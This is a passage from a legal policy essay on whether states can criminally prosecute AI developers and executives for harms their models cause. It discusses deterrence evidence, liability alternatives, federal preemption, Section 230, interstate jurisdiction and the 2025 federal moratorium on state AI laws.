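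Vague wording could still frighten careful executives, because they cannot be sure how a jury will judge them. Tsetis, who cofounded the hair-growth supplement company Nutrafol, replies that personal liability kept him awake at night, made him look for risks that weren't on any checklist, and helped customers trust the company. But one successful founder's experience does not show how many useful products other founders abandoned.

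### Bad news inside the company

A crime that requires proof of knowledge can discourage a company from testing its models and employees from passing on what they find. A tester who expects her memo to become evidence may mention the problem in conversation instead. Her manager may ask the legal department to run the investigation so that the company can claim attorney-client privilege over the findings.

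Tsetis expects the opposite, that a personally liable executive will make sure she hears about problems early. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger depends largely on whether the law accepts ignorance as a defense.

Employees who report a mistake may incriminate themselves. Federal aviation regulators address this problem by generally waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. An AI law could similarly protect employees who report a danger, while still allowing prosecution of executives who ignore them.

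Safety staff have the most reason to worry about criminal penalties, since their job is to know about dangers. In 2022 a federal jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former head of security, of obstructing regulators and concealing a felony over a data breach. He received three years of probation. Prosecutors did not charge Travis Kalanick, who was chief executive when Sullivan learned of the breach. Sullivan's crime was concealment, so the case is no threat to a head of safety who reports honestly. It could still make good candidates wonder whether they would be blamed for their superiors' decisions, and a developer that cannot hire safety staff is likely to become more dangerous.

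### Whom prosecutors choose

Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and prosecuting an unpopular technology company can be good publicity. An ambitious prosecutor might charge the most famous developer, or one whose executives support the other party, rather than the most reckless one. Even an investigation that ends without charges can drive away a company's customers and distract its executives for years.

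Political considerations can also protect a company from prosecution. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, concludes that authorities may weigh broader economic policies when deciding whether to prosecute a company over a death caused by AI. An American state might likewise hesitate to prosecute a developer that has its headquarters or largest data center there.

Baker supports criminal liability despite strong doubts about prosecutors. He expects the Trump administration's Justice Department to use the threat of prosecution to extract payments rather than to protect the public, but he notes that the department is not the only enforcer of criminal law. Having fifty state systems makes it harder for one administration to shield a company, but it also exposes the company to more prosecutors who may be hostile.

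Requiring civil enforcement would not keep politics out, because the same attorneys general bring the civil cases. Slabe reports, for example, that Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI under consumer-protection law after the Hugging Face break-in. A criminal defendant at least has a jury and the reasonable-doubt standard. Defining the crime with clear elements, such as the defendant having received a written warning, would also give prosecutors less room to choose a target first and a legal theory afterward.

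### A gross departure from what?

Recklessness and criminal negligence both require a gross departure from a normal standard of conduct. A jury can judge a surgeon against what other surgeons do, but AI developers have no settled practice on how long to test a model or what failure rate to accept. Axios noted that unsettled norms of reasonable care also make negligence harder for civil plaintiffs to prove. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. If plaintiffs struggle to prove ordinary negligence, prosecutors will have even more difficulty proving a gross departure from normal conduct.

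The lack of an industry standard is a strong objection to charging a developer for running two weeks of tests rather than three. It is a much weaker objection when managers release a model despite a specific warning that it helps people plan shootings, because a jury can judge that decision without a standard. Prosecutors can also compare a developer's conduct with the safety framework it must now publish, although each company writes its own.

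Slabe proposes a new corporate offense modeled on a British one, under which a large organization is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud. In the AI version, the prosecutor would have to prove that the company developed and deployed the system, and that the system caused harm above a set threshold. To avoid conviction, the company would then have to prove that it more likely than not took reasonable precautions. Deployment would include internal use, so the offense could cover a break-in during testing.

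Requiring companies to prove that they took reasonable precautions would give them a strong reason to keep good safety records. But it would not define which precautions are reasonable, and companies would bear the risk of that uncertainty. American courts allow states to make defendants prove some defenses, but they might object here because the only question this defense would settle is whether the company was at fault.

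Slabe helped introduce workplace manslaughter offenses in Australia, where officers can receive up to 25 years in prison if negligence causes a worker's death. He offers this as proof that such laws can pass, but gives no figures on whether fewer workers died afterward.

### Evidence from other corporate crimes

The broadest review of whether punishment deters companies, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), found little consistent effect. It combined research on laws, punishments, inspections and other official measures against corporate offenses such as pollution, price-fixing and safety violations. Of its 25 average effects, 16 pointed toward deterrence, but only four were statistically significant. Two of those four were for regulatory policies, such as inspections, two were for combinations of measures, and none was for punishment alone.

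The evidence on companies is less clear than that result suggests. Ten studies correlated punishment with offending, and their average effect was 0.083, on a scale where zero means no relationship and one means perfect deterrence. The plausible range ran from slightly below zero to 0.18. Six studies of combined measures had an average effect of 0.114, with a range from 0.01 to 0.22. Only the average for combined measures was statistically significant, but the two ranges mostly overlap, so the review doesn't establish that combining measures works better than punishment.

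The underlying studies were also weak. Most of the averages came from fewer than ten studies. Few of these used experiments or could show that the punishment came before the change in behavior, and some asked people what they would do in an imaginary situation. Less rigorous studies tended to find more deterrence, which suggests that the true effects may be smaller than the averages. The punishment category combined fines, arrest and the likelihood of prosecution, so it does not isolate the effect of imprisoning executives.

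*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later analysis of 80 effects from 58 studies, reached similar conclusions. It found that regulatory policy was the only single measure that significantly deterred companies, though not consistently. Combined measures did better. *In Search of Donald Campbell*, a response to the analysis, considers its conclusions credible and stresses regular inspections, which make companies more likely to be caught. In the deterrence calculation, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the fine. For AI, this research gives more support to audits like those Illinois will require than to longer prison sentences.

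### Executives who sign under threat of prison

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a closer test of personal liability. Congress passed it after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires chief executives and chief financial officers of public companies to certify their financial reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the false certification is willful.

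Investors seem to have learned little from certification. In the summer of 2002, federal regulators ordered 947 large companies to certify their accounts under oath, and 688 of them had to do so by August 14. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found that certification did not sway investors, according to Florida State University (2007). Haslem said investors had already worked out which companies were good and which were bad. Their result concerns share prices, though, and executives could have become more careful without investors reacting.

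Other research found signs that the requirements improved financial reporting. Just meeting or narrowly beating earnings forecasts can indicate manipulated figures. After the requirements took effect, companies became less likely to do this in the second, third and fourth quarters. Quarterly accounts also improved at companies that had previously manipulated their earnings aggressively. But these studies compared the years before and after the law, and much else changed at the same time. Congress created a new regulator for auditors, and executives had just watched Enron collapse. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from the threat of prison.

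Executives may also have changed how they manipulate earnings. *Sarbanes-Oxley and earnings quality*, by Crews and Wilson, reviews nearly two decades of research and examines manipulation through accounting estimates separately from manipulation through real business decisions. A company that stops adjusting its estimates can still reach an earnings target by postponing research, which harms the business but leaves the accounts accurate. An AI executive who had to certify safety tests might similarly choose tests that the model was sure to pass.

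Prosecutors have found the certification crime hard to use against chief executives. The first one they charged with it was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals. A jury acquitted him in 2005 on every count over a $2.7 billion accounting fraud, although five of his former chief financial officers had pleaded guilty. The legal commentary *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* argues that Congress should have criminalized recklessness too, since the penalties cover only knowing or willful violations. That would make it harder for executives to escape liability by staying uninformed, but it might also increase the caution that opponents fear.

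### Strict civil liability and punitive damages

Several of the objections to criminal penalties do not apply to civil liability. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, a model bill published by the Future of Life Institute in July 2026, would make frontier developers strictly liable in civil law for catastrophes their models cause. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect, so the lack of a standard of care would not matter, and a developer could not avoid liability by deliberately staying ignorant.

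The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, which it defines as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer that publishes a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, including those involving versions that others had modified. Deployers and users would be exempt, and a developer could not use contracts to make them pay on its behalf.

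A single attack like the one at the bus station would fall far below the threshold. But the bill also allows harms over any 12 months to be combined, so 50 such attacks with two deaths each might qualify if the model caused them all. Causation would still be a problem because the victims would have to show what the chatbot contributed to each attack.

Strict liability does not help if the company cannot pay, and it does not establish blame. It also deters too little when some victims never sue or cannot prove their case, because the developer expects to pay less than the full harm. Punitive damages can make up part of the shortfall. If victims of a $1 billion harm win half the time, adding $1 billion in punitive damages to each successful claim raises the developer's expected payment to the full $1 billion. But the U.S. Supreme Court has said that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive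 damages of more than about nine times the compensation. If victims win less than one case in ten, punitive damages within that limit cannot make up the full shortfall.

Civil suits can also put executives at personal risk without a criminal prosecution. Petrin (2026) points out that harm to outsiders can lead to claims against directors and officers, including derivative claims, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf. However, executives' liability insurance often pays these claims.

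### Insurance and licensing

If a developer might not be able to pay for a catastrophe, the state could require it to buy insurance. Because the insurer would have to pay for the harm, it would have reason to inspect the developer and charge more for dangerous practices. But insurance could also weaken the developer's incentive to be careful, since the insurer would bear the loss. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections outweigh the developer's weaker incentive.

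Existing insurance policies are of little use for catastrophes because they almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Trout recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks only, from a specialized insurer that the developers might own together. An earlier Trout paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), proposed combining this insurance with strict but limited liability that only the developer would bear, as in the nuclear power industry. A limit makes the risk insurable, but victims could go uncompensated for losses above it.

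Dean Ball would instead reduce liability. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests protecting developers from injury suits over users' misuse of their models if they agree to private safety oversight. The bus-station families could then lose their claim against a participating developer. The protection would not cover prosecutions, so criminal law might become the main way to hold that developer responsible for ignoring the memo.

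Of these alternatives, only licensing could block a dangerous model before its release. For large-scale risks, Aguirre ultimately prefers it to liability. He proposes licenses based on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), with stricter requirements for more capable systems. The public seems receptive to the general idea. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reported that a vast majority favored making AI companies meet independent safety benchmarks. A licensing agency would need staff who understood frontier models, and a slow or politically controlled agency could block good models or approve bad ones. But licensing would also make the criminal law clearer, because releasing a model without a license would be an offense that executives could easily recognize and prosecutors could easily prove.

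### What the public thinks

Polls show broad support for holding AI companies liable, but they have mostly asked about companies and compensation rather than executives and prison, so this support may not extend to jailing executives. In The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies*, 79 percent of respondents said companies should definitely or probably be legally liable if following a chatbot's advice leads to harm. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from the advocacy group Demand Progress, found that 62 percent of registered voters wanted people to be able to hold developers or deployers liable for damages from faulty AI recommendations. An older poll in AIPI's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* found 73 percent support for company liability.

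### A crime that most of the arguments support

Most arguments on both sides are compatible with a narrowly defined crime. It would apply to a person who had the authority to stop a release, received a specific and credible warning of serious danger, could have fixed the problem or delayed the release, and went ahead anyway without a good reason. It would also cover someone who hid such a warning from regulators or arranged not to receive it.

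A person who proceeds despite a warning of danger knows what she is doing at the time, so the threat of prison might deter her, and she deserves condemnation if it doesn't. The jury can use the warning to judge her conduct without an industry standard. A careful developer has little to fear. The law would have to protect employees who report dangers so that they keep giving warnings, and regular audits would make their reports harder to suppress.

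In the bus-station case, a chief executive who read the memo and released the model on schedule could be guilty, but the tester who wrote it and an engineer who had no power to stop the release would not be. Tsetis would also punish executives who underfund their safety teams, but nobody has settled how much funding is enough. Opponents could object that a prosecutor might treat any internal disagreement as a warning, so the statute would have to say how specific and serious a warning must be.

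## When existing federal law overrides a state crime

A state cannot enforce even a carefully written crime for AI developers if federal law preempts it. Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services, is the existing federal statute most likely to block a state prosecution. The Constitution also limits how far one state can punish conduct in another. Older prosecutions over cars, factories and immigration show how judges decide whether a state crime can coexist with federal regulation.

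### Express, field and conflict preemption

Federal law can preempt state law in three ways, which Justice Anthony Kennedy described in *Arizona v. United States* (2012). In express preemption, Congress writes the override into the statute. In field preemption, Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly, or the federal interest in it is so dominant, that states may not add their own rules, even identical ones. Conflict preemption applies when nobody could obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve.

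Suppose Congress required developers to keep users' conversations confidential, and a state made it a crime not to report violent ones to the police. No developer could obey both laws. It is harder to tell when a state law is an obstacle to federal policy. If a federal agency had to weigh a model's risks and benefits before licensing it, a state that prosecuted the developer for releasing a licensed model might be undoing the agency's decision, even though the developer could have obeyed both governments by keeping the model off the market.

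Judges start by assuming that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional police powers unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". This assumption helps prosecutors because punishing crime is one of the oldest of those powers, but it may not help them against a federal clause that expressly overrides state law. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, note that lawyers have debated this point, and in 2016 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to apply the assumption to such a clause in a case about Puerto Rico's debts.

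Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch would make implied preemption much rarer. When the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Social Security number convictions in *Kansas v. Garcia*, they argued that judges should stop striking down state laws as obstacles to Congress's purposes, because judges have to guess at purposes that don't appear in the statute.

### The Ford Pinto trial

Indiana's reckless-homicide case against Ford also tested whether a state could charge a manufacturer whose products the federal government already regulated. On August 10, 1978, a speeding van hit a 1973 Pinto from behind on a highway near Goshen, starting a fatal fire. The local prosecutor, Michael Cosentino, persuaded a grand jury to indict Ford.

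Ford asked the judge to dismiss the charges, arguing among other things that the federal car safety statute preempted them. Its lawyers wrote in an early brief that whether to prosecute manufacturers over accidents was such a large policy question that Congress had to address it first, according to a Newsweek article reprinted in *Ford Pinto Trial 45 Years Later* (2025). They also objected that Indiana was applying a 1977 corporate crime law to a car built in 1973.

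The judge let the case go ahead and, according to TIME's *A charge of company crime*, accepted Cosentino's argument that the charge was about leaving the car on Indiana's roads despite knowing of the defect, rather than about the original design. A state could reason the same way about a developer that keeps offering an old model after learning it is dangerous, even if the legislature created the crime after the model's release.

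Federal regulation still helped Ford at the trial. In *Is Pinto a Criminal?*, the law professor Richard Epstein observed that the car seemed to have met every federal safety rule in force when Ford built it. Douglas Toms, a former head of the federal car safety agency, testified for Ford that the 1973 Pinto was no more likely to catch fire than other subcompacts of that year. The judge excluded Ford's crash tests of earlier Pintos because the 1973 design was different. An AI developer might similarly try to exclude tests of an earlier version of its model.

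The jurors' first vote was eight to four for acquittal, and in March 1980 they acquitted Ford unanimously. Some said afterward that they did not think the car was safe but that the evidence was too weak to convict. Ford, which faced a maximum fine of $30,000, had reportedly spent more than $1 million on its defense, while Cosentino had a trial budget of $20,000.

Epstein thought Cosentino should never have brought the case. Civil courts expect manufacturers to weigh the cost of a precaution against the injuries it would prevent, so he thought a state should not treat the same calculation as reckless homicide. He would have required proof that Ford's own officials believed the design was unreasonably dangerous. Managers in the bus-station case who read the testers' memo and agreed with it would meet even that test.

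Because the Pinto case ended in acquittal, no appeals court reviewed the refusal to dismiss the charges, so the case is weak precedent on preemption. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a civil suit over a 1987 car with no driver's airbag, the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted the same federal statute. One clause of the statute preempted state safety standards, and another preserved common-law liability. The justices held that the preemption clause did not bar the suit, but five of the nine blocked it anyway because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. If a federal rule gave AI developers a similar choice of safeguards, a state might be unable to prosecute a developer for choosing any permitted option.

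### Poisoned workers in Illinois and New York

The clearest rulings in favor of state prosecutors come from cases about dangerous workplaces. In 1984 a Cook County grand jury indicted Chicago Magnet Wire, which coated wire with chemicals, and five of its officers and managers on charges including aggravated battery and reckless conduct. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989), prosecutors alleged that the defendants knowingly exposed 42 employees to toxic substances without proper ventilation or safety equipment, and the workers reportedly suffered nerve and lung disorders, among other problems.

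Two lower courts threw out the charges because the federal Occupational Safety and Health Act already regulated the same conduct. The Act generally bars states from enforcing their own workplace safety standards on subjects a federal standard covers, unless federal officials approve the state's plan. The defendants argued that prosecuting them amounted to setting a standard.

The Illinois Supreme Court disagreed in *People v. Chicago Magnet Wire* (1989). The judges reasoned that criminal law applies throughout society and exists to punish as well as to prevent injuries. They also thought the federal penalties were too light for Congress to have intended them to be the only ones. A willful violation that killed a worker carried at most six months in prison, and one that caused a serious injury carried no criminal penalty under the Act. Congress had expressly preserved employers' liability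 under state injury law, which, like criminal law, influences how they run their businesses. The defendants' reading would have turned a law meant to protect workers into "a grant of immunity" for employers who hurt them.

The managers of a thermometer factory in Brooklyn, New York, hid part of their business from federal inspectors. In a cellar with almost no ventilation, workers crushed broken thermometers to recover the mercury, and the vapor reached nearly five times the federal limit. One worker, Vidal Rodriguez, developed brain damage. When inspectors learned of the operation in 1985 and confronted the company's president, William Pymm, he denied that it existed.

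A jury convicted Pymm, another executive and two companies of assault, reckless endangerment and other crimes. The trial judge set the verdict aside, holding that federal law preempted the prosecution, but an appeals court reinstated it and New York's highest court agreed. In *People v. Pymm* (1990), Chief Judge Sol Wachtler described the federal penalties as a minimum that states could add to. Congress had worried that states would weaken their safety rules to attract industry, and tougher punishment for assault does not encourage that.

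Both courts considered whether an employer could follow every federal standard and still face prosecution. The Illinois judges thought this unlikely in practice, and Wachtler agreed with a lower court that the concern was "hollow". This is the weakest part of their reasoning, because Indiana had prosecuted Ford over a car that apparently complied with federal rules.

Other states' highest courts reached the same result. Michigan's highest court allowed a manslaughter charge against a supervisor over an employee's death, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *People v. Hegedus* (1989). In Texas, an intermediate court had ordered acquittals for a company and its president after a trench collapse killed two workers. The state's highest criminal court rejected the preemption argument, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Sabine Consol., Inc. v. State* (1991). These decisions are close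 precedents for charging a regulated company with an ordinary crime, though they don't bind courts in Florida or Tennessee.

The U.S. Department of Justice had also told Congress that the workplace safety law did not generally preempt state crimes such as manslaughter and assault. The Illinois judges welcomed this view but said it did not bind them. If today's department argued that federal law blocked a state prosecution of an AI developer, judges could likewise disagree.

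### Arizona's immigration crimes

After the U.S. government sued, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down two new crimes in Arizona's 2010 immigration law because Congress had already regulated the area in detail. Section 3 made it a state misdemeanor to break the federal rules on registering and carrying registration papers. Section 5(C) made it a misdemeanor for unauthorized immigrants to seek or perform work, punishable by up to six months in jail and a $2,500 fine.

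Section 3 failed because alien registration was an exclusively federal field. Arizona argued that it was only enforcing the federal government's own rules. Kennedy replied that this would let the state prosecute people whom federal officials had decided not to prosecute. The punishments also differed, because Arizona's law ruled out probation, which federal law allowed. The Congressional Research Service's *Arizona v. United States* (2012) concludes that copying federal law does not protect a state crime from preemption.

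Arizona made it a crime to work without authorization, which federal law did not. Congress had made it illegal to hire unauthorized workers but had considered and rejected criminal penalties for the workers themselves, which a commission it set up had called "unnecessary and unworkable". Arizona's law was therefore an obstacle to a deliberate choice by Congress. In 1976, before Congress had made that choice, the Supreme Court upheld a California law that penalized employers, because the federal government then had little involvement in the subject. AI is in a similar position today. Congress has not enacted a comprehensive scheme, and its failure to pass a law does not by itself preempt state law.

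Kansas won in *Garcia* partly because it relied on the workers' tax forms. The workers had put the same false numbers on federal work-authorization forms, but federal law restricts how states can use those forms, so Kansas dropped the charges based on them. The U.S. Supreme Court majority treated tax fraud as a separate subject from permission to work. Congress had also made lying on tax forms a federal crime, and had not decided to shield people who did so from prosecution.

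Justice Stephen Breyer called this a "colossal loophole" in his dissent, because new employees usually fill out both forms together. He would have considered what the Kansas prosecutions did as well as the wording of the statutes. An AI developer could use his argument against a prosecutor who brought fraud or manslaughter charges to impose AI regulation that federal law forbids, but the argument lost in 2020. SCOTUSblog predicted that the decision would encourage states to use their criminal laws to regulate unauthorized employment.

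Kennedy also cited an earlier decision holding that states may not punish people for defrauding the federal Food and Drug Administration. New York would therefore have difficulty prosecuting a vice president who sent a false risk summary to a federal agency rather than to the state's AI office.

| Prosecution or law | State crime | Federal law on the subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, Indiana | Reckless homicide | Car safety standards, with common-law liability preserved | Trial allowed, then acquittal |
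| Chicago Magnet Wire, Illinois | Aggravated battery and reckless conduct | Minimum workplace standards, with light criminal penalties | Prosecution allowed |
| Pymm, New York | Assault and reckless endangerment | The same workplace law | Convictions reinstated |
| Garcia and others, Kansas | Identity theft and false information | Limits on using work-authorization forms, but no bar on using tax forms | Convictions upheld |
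| Arizona, Section 3 | Breaking federal registration rules | A complete federal registration system | Struck down |
| Arizona, Section 5(C) | Working without authorization | Penalties for employers, with criminal penalties for workers rejected | Struck down |

State and federal law overlapped in most of these cases, so overlap alone doesn't explain the results. The states won when they charged ordinary crimes, such as assault and fraud, and Congress had either set a minimum standard or left the particular conduct for them to regulate. Arizona lost when it created crimes specifically for a federally regulated group. If Congress passed an AI safety statute, a special felony for developers would be more vulnerable to implied preemption than a manslaughter charge. The manslaughter charge could still be preempted, since *Geier* shows that even ordinary liability can conflict with a specific federal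 decision.

### Section 230 and the Backpage prosecution

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act limits state prosecutions of online services. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026) explains that it prohibits courts from treating such a service as the publisher or speaker of content that someone else provided. It bars liability under "any State or local law that is inconsistent with this section", including state criminal law, but does not affect federal criminal law. Federal prosecutors can therefore sometimes charge a website when state prosecutors cannot.

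One example is California's prosecution of the people behind Backpage, a classified-ads website known for sex ads. In October 2016 the state charged its chief executive, Carl Ferrer, with pimping, including pimping minors, and its two controlling shareholders, Michael Lacey and James Larkin, with conspiracy. A Sacramento judge dismissed the case that December because the charges depended on ads that other people had written.

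Two weeks later, prosecutors filed new charges that also accused the three men of money laundering and alleged that Backpage had created its own content by reusing escorts' ads on sister sites. In August 2017 another Sacramento judge dismissed the pimping charges again. He ruled that reposting the ads did not make them Backpage's own content and said that only Congress could change the law. But he let most of the money-laundering charges proceed because they did not depend on treating the men as publishers. Those charges concerned how the defendants had allegedly disguised payments to deceive banks and card companies that would not knowingly deal with Backpage. Ferrer pleaded guilty to money laundering in 2018.

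Congress amended Section 230 the same year to let states bring certain charges over sex trafficking and prostitution if the conduct would also constitute specified federal crimes. The amendment contains no similar exception for murder, manslaughter or assault.

### Whether a chatbot's answer is someone else's content

Section 230 could protect an AI developer from state prosecution only if the chatbot's answers came from "another information content provider". The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the content. In the bus-station case, the developer's model generated the advice to the gunman, whereas users wrote the ads on Backpage.

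The developer could reply that the user asked for the advice and that the facts in it came from other people's writing in the training data. Section 230 has protected search engines that show short extracts from websites, and a chatbot that quoted a published bus timetable would be doing something similar. The argument is much weaker when a chatbot recommends which gun to bring, because no website's author gave this user that advice. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text goes beyond selecting or arranging other people's content and would not be protected. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also said that it does not cover what a chatbot composes.

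Courts disagree about whether federal law protects companies even when their software only recommends users' posts. In 2024 the Third Circuit held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, in a case about a 10-year-old girl who died after seeing videos of a choking challenge. In February 2025 the Fourth Circuit rejected a lawsuit claiming that Facebook's recommendations had helped radicalize Dylann Roof, because arranging users' posts was part of publishing them. A chatbot developer contributes more to the content than either platform did, so a ruling for Facebook does not mean that OpenAI would win.

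Two early chatbot rulings, both from May 2025, left open whether Section 230 protects companies from liability for what their chatbots say. A Georgia judge rejected a radio host's defamation suit over false statements by ChatGPT because the host had not met the requirements of defamation law. The ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida suit over a teenager's suicide, addressed free speech and product liability. Neither company had relied on Section 230.

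Prosecutors can reduce the risk by charging conduct that has nothing to do with publishing. If the developer's managers deleted the testers' memo or lied to a state agency about it, Section 230 would not protect them, just as it did not protect Backpage's executives from the money-laundering charges. A charge based on defective design might also survive. After three young men died in a high-speed crash, parents sued Snap over a feature that displayed how fast a user was traveling. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit appeals court let the civil case proceed because the claim was about the product Snap had designed, not about anyone's posts.

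The deployer may have a better Section 230 defense than the developer, because it can argue that another company's model generated the answer and that the content therefore came from that company. Section 230 could then protect the study app while leaving the company that trained its model open to prosecution. The deployer's defense would weaken if it had retrained the model or instructed it to answer questions it would otherwise refuse.

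### Prosecuting a developer in another state

If the attack took place in Florida but the developer trained and released its model in California, Florida could still prosecute. In *Strassheim v. Daily* (1911), Michigan had charged a Chicago man with helping to sell old machinery to a state prison as new. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a state may punish acts done elsewhere if they were intended to produce, and did produce, harmful effects within its borders.

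A reckless developer does not intend anyone's death, so the defense could argue that Holmes's rule does not apply. Florida's statute is broader and covers a crime if either the conduct or the result that forms part of the offense occurs in the state. For homicide, the result includes the death. A company that offers its chatbot to Floridians would struggle to claim it had no reason to expect effects there.

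Tennessee's original felony would have been harder to apply to models trained in other states. The crime consisted only of training the model, so if a developer trained it in California, no part of the crime would have taken place in Tennessee. A law making it a crime to offer a dangerous chatbot to people in Tennessee would avoid this problem.

Even if Florida has jurisdiction, it may not be able to get an executive into court. The Constitution requires states to return fugitives, but someone who was never in Florida is not a fugitive from it. In 2025 Louisiana indicted a New York doctor, Margaret Carpenter, for allegedly prescribing abortion pills to a patient in Louisiana. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, refused to extradite her. A governor might protect a local AI executive in the same way. A company is easier to reach, because a state can serve a summons on the company's registered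 agent in the state and seize its assets there.

### The dormant Commerce Clause

Courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden that commerce too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause.

Technology companies used to have a stronger version of this argument. In 1997 a federal judge blocked a New York law that made it a crime to send minors sexually explicit material online. She reasoned that websites cannot easily keep out visitors from one state, so New York was in practice regulating the whole internet.

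The U.S. Supreme Court weakened that reasoning in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had made it a misdemeanor to sell pork from pigs whose mothers had been kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. The producers argued that a state law is nearly always invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. All nine justices rejected that rule, and five upheld the dismissal of the suit.

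*Ross* helps states that regulate what companies sell within their borders. A state could make it a crime to offer residents a chatbot that had failed a safety test, even if the developer had to change how it trained the model everywhere. But Gorsuch distinguished such laws from those that directly regulate transactions elsewhere between people with no connection to the state. Florida would have much more trouble defending a law that banned a developer from training a model in California if the developer never offered that model to Floridians. The injunction Uthmeier has requested against OpenAI could raise the same issue, because it would restrict the development of new models.

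A developer could also argue that a law's burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. The justices in *Ross* divided over this test, but six of them thought courts could still apply it to laws like California's. The argument would be stronger if two states required incompatible safeguards, since a developer cannot easily train a separate frontier model for each state. It would be weak against an ordinary homicide statute, which applies to everyone.

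### The bus-station case under current law

Neither express nor field preemption would prevent Florida from charging the developer with manslaughter today, because no federal statute governs when a company may release a language model. Federal law also does not require the developer to give the advice that helped the gunman. Under *Garcia*, neither overlapping federal crimes nor the White House's opposition to state AI laws would displace the state charge.

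The developer would still invoke Section 230 and the First Amendment. A judge would probably reject the Section 230 defense for the advice about the gun, but would be less certain to reject it for an answer that only repeated a published timetable. The deployer could plausibly win dismissal if it had only passed on the developer's answers.

Florida's charge would not discriminate against out-of-state companies, and the deaths in the state would give its courts jurisdiction. But if the chief executive had never been in Florida, the state might have to prosecute the developer without her. The state would still have to prove a guilty mind and causation.

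## The 2025 moratorium and its exception for criminal penalties

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years but exempted any rule whose violation was a crime. A state could have protected an AI rule from preemption by making its violation a misdemeanor. The Senate dropped the exception for crimes in June and removed the whole moratorium on July 1.

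### How the exception got into the bill

The moratorium was section 43201 of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill mostly about taxes and spending. Republicans were trying to pass the bill through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. The House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025) wrote the first version, which barred states and local governments from enforcing laws "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. This version exempted some laws, such as those that made AI easier to deploy, but not criminal laws.

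The House Rules Committee, which prepares bills for the floor, added the exception for crimes, according to Hendrix and Lima-Strong's *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comparative Print*, which marks the changes between the two versions of the bill, lists the exception as new text. The committee approved the revised bill 8 to 4 on May 21, according to House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 1* (2025), and the House passed it 215 to 214 the next day. The House never voted separately on the exception because it adopted the revised text when it approved the rules for the debate.

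A spokesperson for the Energy and Commerce Committee told IAPP that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups. The spokesperson said the changes were important for enforcing laws against child sexual abuse material and for preserving criminal penalties for AI abuses. The exception covered every state crime, including any that a state might create for AI developers, although an exception for child sexual abuse material alone would have achieved the first aim.

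### What the words covered

The main clause of the House bill covered state laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI in interstate commerce, according to the text reproduced in Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025). A "rule of construction", an instruction to judges on how to read a law, preserved two groups of state laws. Paragraph (A) preserved laws that promote AI or treat it like other technology. Paragraph (B) preserved "any provision of a law or regulation", but only "to the extent that the violation of such provision carries a criminal penalty".

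Most of the words in paragraph (B) would have affected which laws survived:

- **"Any provision"** meant that judges would consider each rule separately. A statute with one criminal section and nine civil ones could have lost the nine.
- **"To the extent that"** narrowed the exception further. If a state punished only intentional violations as crimes, it could have kept enforcing the rule against intentional violations but probably not against careless ones.
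- **"Carries"** referred to the penalty in the statute, so a state could have kept a crime that its prosecutors had never charged.
- **"A criminal penalty"** had no minimum. A $50 fine would have counted as much as a life sentence, as long as the fine was criminal.

The exception applied to criminal penalties whether or not the offense required a guilty mind or an injury, and it treated developers and users alike. Since courts usually accept a legislature's decision to call a penalty civil or criminal, each state would largely have decided which of its AI laws survived by choosing which penalties to call criminal.

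### A disclosure rule in two versions

Suppose a state requires every developer to test whether its model gives advice on violent attacks, and to publish the results before releasing the model. One version of the law sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million for violations, while the other makes them a misdemeanor with a maximum fine of $500.

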